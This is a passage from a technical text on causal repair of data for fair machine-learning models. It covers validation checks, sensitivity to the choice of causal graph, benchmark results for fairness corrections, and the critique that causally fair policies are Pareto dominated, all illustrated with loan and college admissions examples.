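The repaired datasets have identical approval rates. However, equalising postcodes does not remove the preference for good postcodes, so the gap in approval rates doubles when the model is used on real applicants.

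### Five checks

The analyst should set aside some of the real records before repairing the rest, and then run these checks in order.

| Check | Sign of failure |
|---|---|
| Measure the causal effects again | An unfair effect above the threshold, in either direction |
| Apply a trained model to the real people set aside | A larger gap than in the repaired data |
| Measure the model's predictive power | An AUC near 0.5, or accuracy no better than always predicting the more common outcome |
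| Repeat the comparisons in small subgroups | A gap that the average hides, or too few people to tell |
| Repeat the analysis under rival causal graphs | A verdict that depends on the graph |

When measuring the effects again, the analyst should combine the new lending table with the original tables for postcode and income. The effect through postcode is 8 points with the real postcodes, but zero with the equalised ones, because the two groups of synthetic applicants no longer differ in postcode.

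The gap among real people should be close to the 8 points that the fairness principle allows here, not zero. The analyst should also measure this gap at the cut-off the bank will use. If the bank approves everyone with a prediction above 50%, then under either repair it will approve all high earners and nobody else, and the gap will be 20 points.

Chance can hide a real improvement or produce a false one. Golob and colleagues found that results varied about as much between random seeds as between repairs, so they compared each run with one that was identical except for the repair. Even with this comparison, cutting the direct link made no detectable difference on the Adult dataset for any of their three families of generators. The gap shrank by 1.9 points for the marginals-based generators (margin of error 2.2), by 2.0 for the GANs (margin 3.4) and by 0.1 for the diffusion generators (margin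 0.9).

The check on predictive power catches data that look fair only because a model can't learn anything from them. Some of the link-cutting generators produced such data.

Analysts often have too few people from small subgroups to measure a gap precisely. The margin of error on an 8-point gap in approvals is about 4 points with 1,000 real applicants from each group, but about 14 points with 100 from each, which is too wide to distinguish a gap of 8 points from one of 16. Groups defined by a combination of attributes are smaller still. Golob and colleagues report the largest gap for any one protected attribute, which could miss a disadvantage specific to a combination, such as one affecting only black women.

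### Checking under rival graphs

An analyst who uses the same wrong graph for the repair and the check may find nothing wrong. Kareem and Çeliktaş simulated a lender that discriminated directly against women. With the correct graph, they estimated that the unfair influence of gender determined 43% of decisions. When they left out the arrow from gender to the decision, the estimate fell to 1.2%, well below their 5% limit. Adding a false arrow changed the estimate only slightly, to 44.5%.

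The lender approved 45% of men and 16% of women, and that gap would still have been a warning. The finding also held in the sensitivity analysis, where the lower end of the estimate was about 21% under the strongest hidden common cause tested.

Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, built a tool to search for causal graphs that change the effect of a fairness practice. It infers a graph from a dataset, generates new data from different versions of the graph, trains a model on each new dataset and compares the practice's effect across the models. One practice they tested was keeping all the non-protected columns, because earlier studies had found that dropping some tends to increase unfairness.

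Researchers generated data from two causal graphs of the Adult dataset that differ only in the direction of the arrow between gender and occupation. They then measured the gap between men and women in true positive rate, the share of actual high earners the model identifies. When gender influenced occupation, dropping the columns for working hours and marital status widened the gap by 15 points. Dropping columns narrowed it in every case, by up to 13 points, when occupation influenced gender.

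This difference must come from the simplified linear models that Monjezi and colleagues fitted to each graph, or from chance. The direction of the arrow can't explain it, because the two graphs are Markov equivalent and would have generated identical data if fitted perfectly. An arrow from occupation to gender is also hard to defend, although they suggest that it could represent how occupations shape perceptions of gender. Their result is better evidence that a practice can backfire after small changes in the data.

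### Accuracy against biased decisions

Most tests of repaired data score a model by how well it predicts the old decisions, so removing discrimination lowers the score. Van Breugel and colleagues point out that someone who went by this score alone would choose the most biased of their synthetic datasets.

In the loan example, cutting the lender's use of race and postcode lowers the AUC on the old decisions from 0.79 to 0.72. On decisions made by the repaired rule, the models from before and after the cut both have an AUC of 0.70, because both rank every high earner above every low earner and only income affects approval under that rule. The drop of 0.07 on the old decisions occurred only because the second model could no longer predict the lender's preferences for race and postcode.

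The repaired rule is a fairer standard than the old decisions, but it doesn't show who would have repaid a loan. A lender should also test the model against the repayment records of the people it approved.

### Adding bias on purpose

Researchers can test a repair without relying on biased labels by adding a known bias to a dataset, repairing it and comparing the result with the original, as van Breugel and colleagues did in their credit experiment. This test shows whether the repair can undo that particular kind of bias.

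Scoring a repair by how closely it restores the original data can't show that those data were fair. Suppose an analyst turns a quarter of the bank's approvals in $c^-$ into refusals, so that the approval rate there falls from 44% to 33%. A repair that restored the original records exactly would get a perfect score, but the 26-point gap would remain. A repair that also removed the bank's bonus for $c^+$ would score worse.

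The choice of simulated bias also affects what a test can show. *FairSelect* (2026) uses simulated clinical datasets, each built to isolate one source of bias, but describes the set as not completely exhaustive. Angelozzi and Arcolezi adjusted the settings of their simulated data until the fairness measures showed strong bias. Strong bias makes the effects of a correction easier to see, but a correction that works on strong, simple bias may work less well on the bias in real records.

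Analysts can also add bias to data to test the algorithms that search for causal graphs. *A bias injection technique* reports that even moderate bias can make these algorithms miss links, particularly those from protected attributes to decisions. The resulting graph could then omit the link that most needs repair.

### What independent benchmarks found

Caton and Haas (2020), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, surveyed the field when most of these methods were new. They reported the argument that correcting the data is the most flexible approach because it works with any model trained later. But they noted that whoever corrects the data has no direct control over what that model optimises.

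Angelozzi and Arcolezi's July 2026 benchmark tests how much this matters. They applied eight established corrections, none of them causal, to models trained on differentially private synthetic data, using three types of classifier, 12 privacy levels and 20 random seeds. They measured every result on original records set aside for testing, which describe real people in three of the four datasets and simulated people in the fourth. The table compares models with and without a correction.

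| Gap between groups in | Average change, points | Comparisons in which the gap narrowed |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions | −8.8 | 74% |
| True positive rates | −11.9 | 73% |
| Accuracy | +2.0 | 40% |

The corrections usually brought the groups' rates of positive predictions closer together, but on average they widened the difference in the model's accuracy between groups. An analyst who compares only the rates of positive predictions would miss this.

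Correcting the data reduced disparities but also lowered accuracy. Reweighing was the most dependable correction, while disparate impact removal had little effect. Adjusting the predictions balanced accuracy and fairness better than correcting the data in 73% of comparisons, and better than constraining the training in 79%. The average advantages were small, at 0.020 and 0.029 on a scale where a perfect model scores 0.

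Not every adjustment to predictions is safe, however. Calibrated equalised odds, which is meant to equalise error rates while keeping predicted probabilities accurate, gave inconsistent results. When Golob and colleagues ran the same benchmark with the generator MST and strong privacy, the method widened the gap on Compas from 10.9 to 48.5 points. Monjezi and colleagues found that neither this method nor one that sets a separate cut-off for each group was robust in most cases.

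The benchmark covers only two protected groups at a time, so it provides no evidence about combinations such as race and sex. For someone doing causal repair, it is most useful as a source of simple methods to compare against. If reweighing the records gives an equally small gap and better predictions, the causal method needs another justification, such as preserving an influence that the analyst considers fair.

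### Selection and error rates

The real people set aside for testing come from the same records as everyone else, so testing on them can't show who is missing from those records. Suppose half the low earners in $c^-$ never apply for a loan because they expect a refusal. High earners then make up 57% of applicants from $c^-$ instead of 40%. If a model predicts 77% for high earners and 37% for low earners, the test would show a gap of only 1 point between $c^-$ and the other group. The gap would be 8 points if the missing low earners began to apply.

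Repaired data also can't guarantee equal error rates. *DECAF* excludes fairness principles of this kind because they depend more directly on the downstream model. In the loan example, suppose that 80% of high earners and 60% of low earners would repay, whatever their race. A bank that approves only predictions above 50% will accept all the high earners and none of the low earners. It will approve 67% of the people in $c^+$ who would repay, but only 47% of those in $c^-$. With a cut-off of 30%, it will approve everyone, so both figures will be 100%. The training data are the same in both cases, so the person who repairs them can't control the error rates without also controlling the cut-off.

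### Policies that everyone could improve on

In *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences*, Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues (2022) object to the fairness principles themselves. They prove that almost any decision policy that satisfies counterfactual or path-specific fairness is "strongly Pareto dominated", meaning that every decision-maker in a broad class would prefer another policy that stays within the limit on positive decisions.

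One study simulated a college with 100,000 applicants. The college sees each applicant's race and test score, and wants both more graduates and more students from a disadvantaged group. For each causal fairness principle the study tested, the college could have had more of both under a different policy. Counterfactual fairness required the college to admit applicants by lottery, with the same chance for everyone regardless of score.

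The proof of the lottery result starts with the applicants who have the highest chance of admission. Counterfactual fairness requires their chance to equal the average chance across all the test scores they might have had in the other group. Since theirs is the highest chance, the average can equal it only if every chance in the average does. If they could have had any score in the other group, everyone in that group must therefore have the same chance as they do. The same argument in the opposite direction extends this to everyone in their own group.

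The result also applies to the loan example if the bank knows only race, postcode and income. The earlier counterfactually fair scoring rule avoided the lottery by using the random numbers behind postcode and income, which no bank can observe. With the repayment rates above, a lottery that approved 57% of all applicants would have 70% of its loans repaid. If the bank still approved 57% of each group but started with the high earners, 77% would be repaid. It could then move a few approvals from $c^+$ to $c^-$ and still have both higher repayment and more diversity than the lottery.

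The general theorem depends on several assumptions:

- Decision-makers agree on which applicants are worth accepting and on how to rank applicants within each group. They differ only in how much they value diversity.
- "Almost every" distribution excludes special cases, which are as unlikely as a random point landing exactly on a given line.
- The path-specific condition must hold separately for at least two kinds of applicant. The theorem therefore doesn't cover a limit on the average effect in the whole population, like those in Zhang and colleagues' quadratic programme.
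- A person's real test score must not determine the score they would have had in the other group.

Fair data adaptation violates the last assumption for continuous variables, because it assumes people keep their ranks. Nilforoshan and colleagues acknowledge that the lottery result fails if race changes every test score by the same amount. The college could then be fair by using cut-offs that differ by that amount. They consider such fixed relationships exceptional, and the earlier doubts about rank preservation support that view.

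One reply is that the better policies may be illegal because they use a different cut-off for each group, which US law forbids for employment tests. *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023) argues that social consensus and legal requirements usually settle which causal influences are allowed. An employer has to meet the legal requirements even if every manager would prefer another policy.

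Another reply is that the decision-makers' goals may be unfair. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Peters (2023), in *Unfair Utility Functions and First Steps Towards Improving Them*, imagine an employer who wants to maximise the number of satisfied customers, which depends on the quality of an employee's work and the hours they work. Parental leave reduces those hours, so the employer has a reason to guess from an application who will take it. A policy based on such guesses can satisfy counterfactual fairness with respect to parental leave, because future leave has no effect on the application. They propose changing the goal by adjusting hours for parental leave, then choosing the best policy for the new goal. They agree with Nilforoshan and colleagues that constraining the policy is the wrong approach, but deny that a policy is acceptable just because it serves everyone's existing goals.

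Silva describes counterfactual fairness as a procedure for choosing what information a predictor may use. On this view, a fair predictor doesn't have to produce the best admissions policy, and a college could still pursue diversity in a separate step. This weakens the objection to repairing data for prediction, but not the objection to using counterfactual fairness as the only rule for decisions.

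Nilforoshan and colleagues would instead include diversity among the goals and choose the policy with the best expected results. That requires agreement on how much weight to give diversity and good estimates of each decision's outcome. A bank would need to know whether the applicants it refused would have repaid, which it can't learn from its own records.
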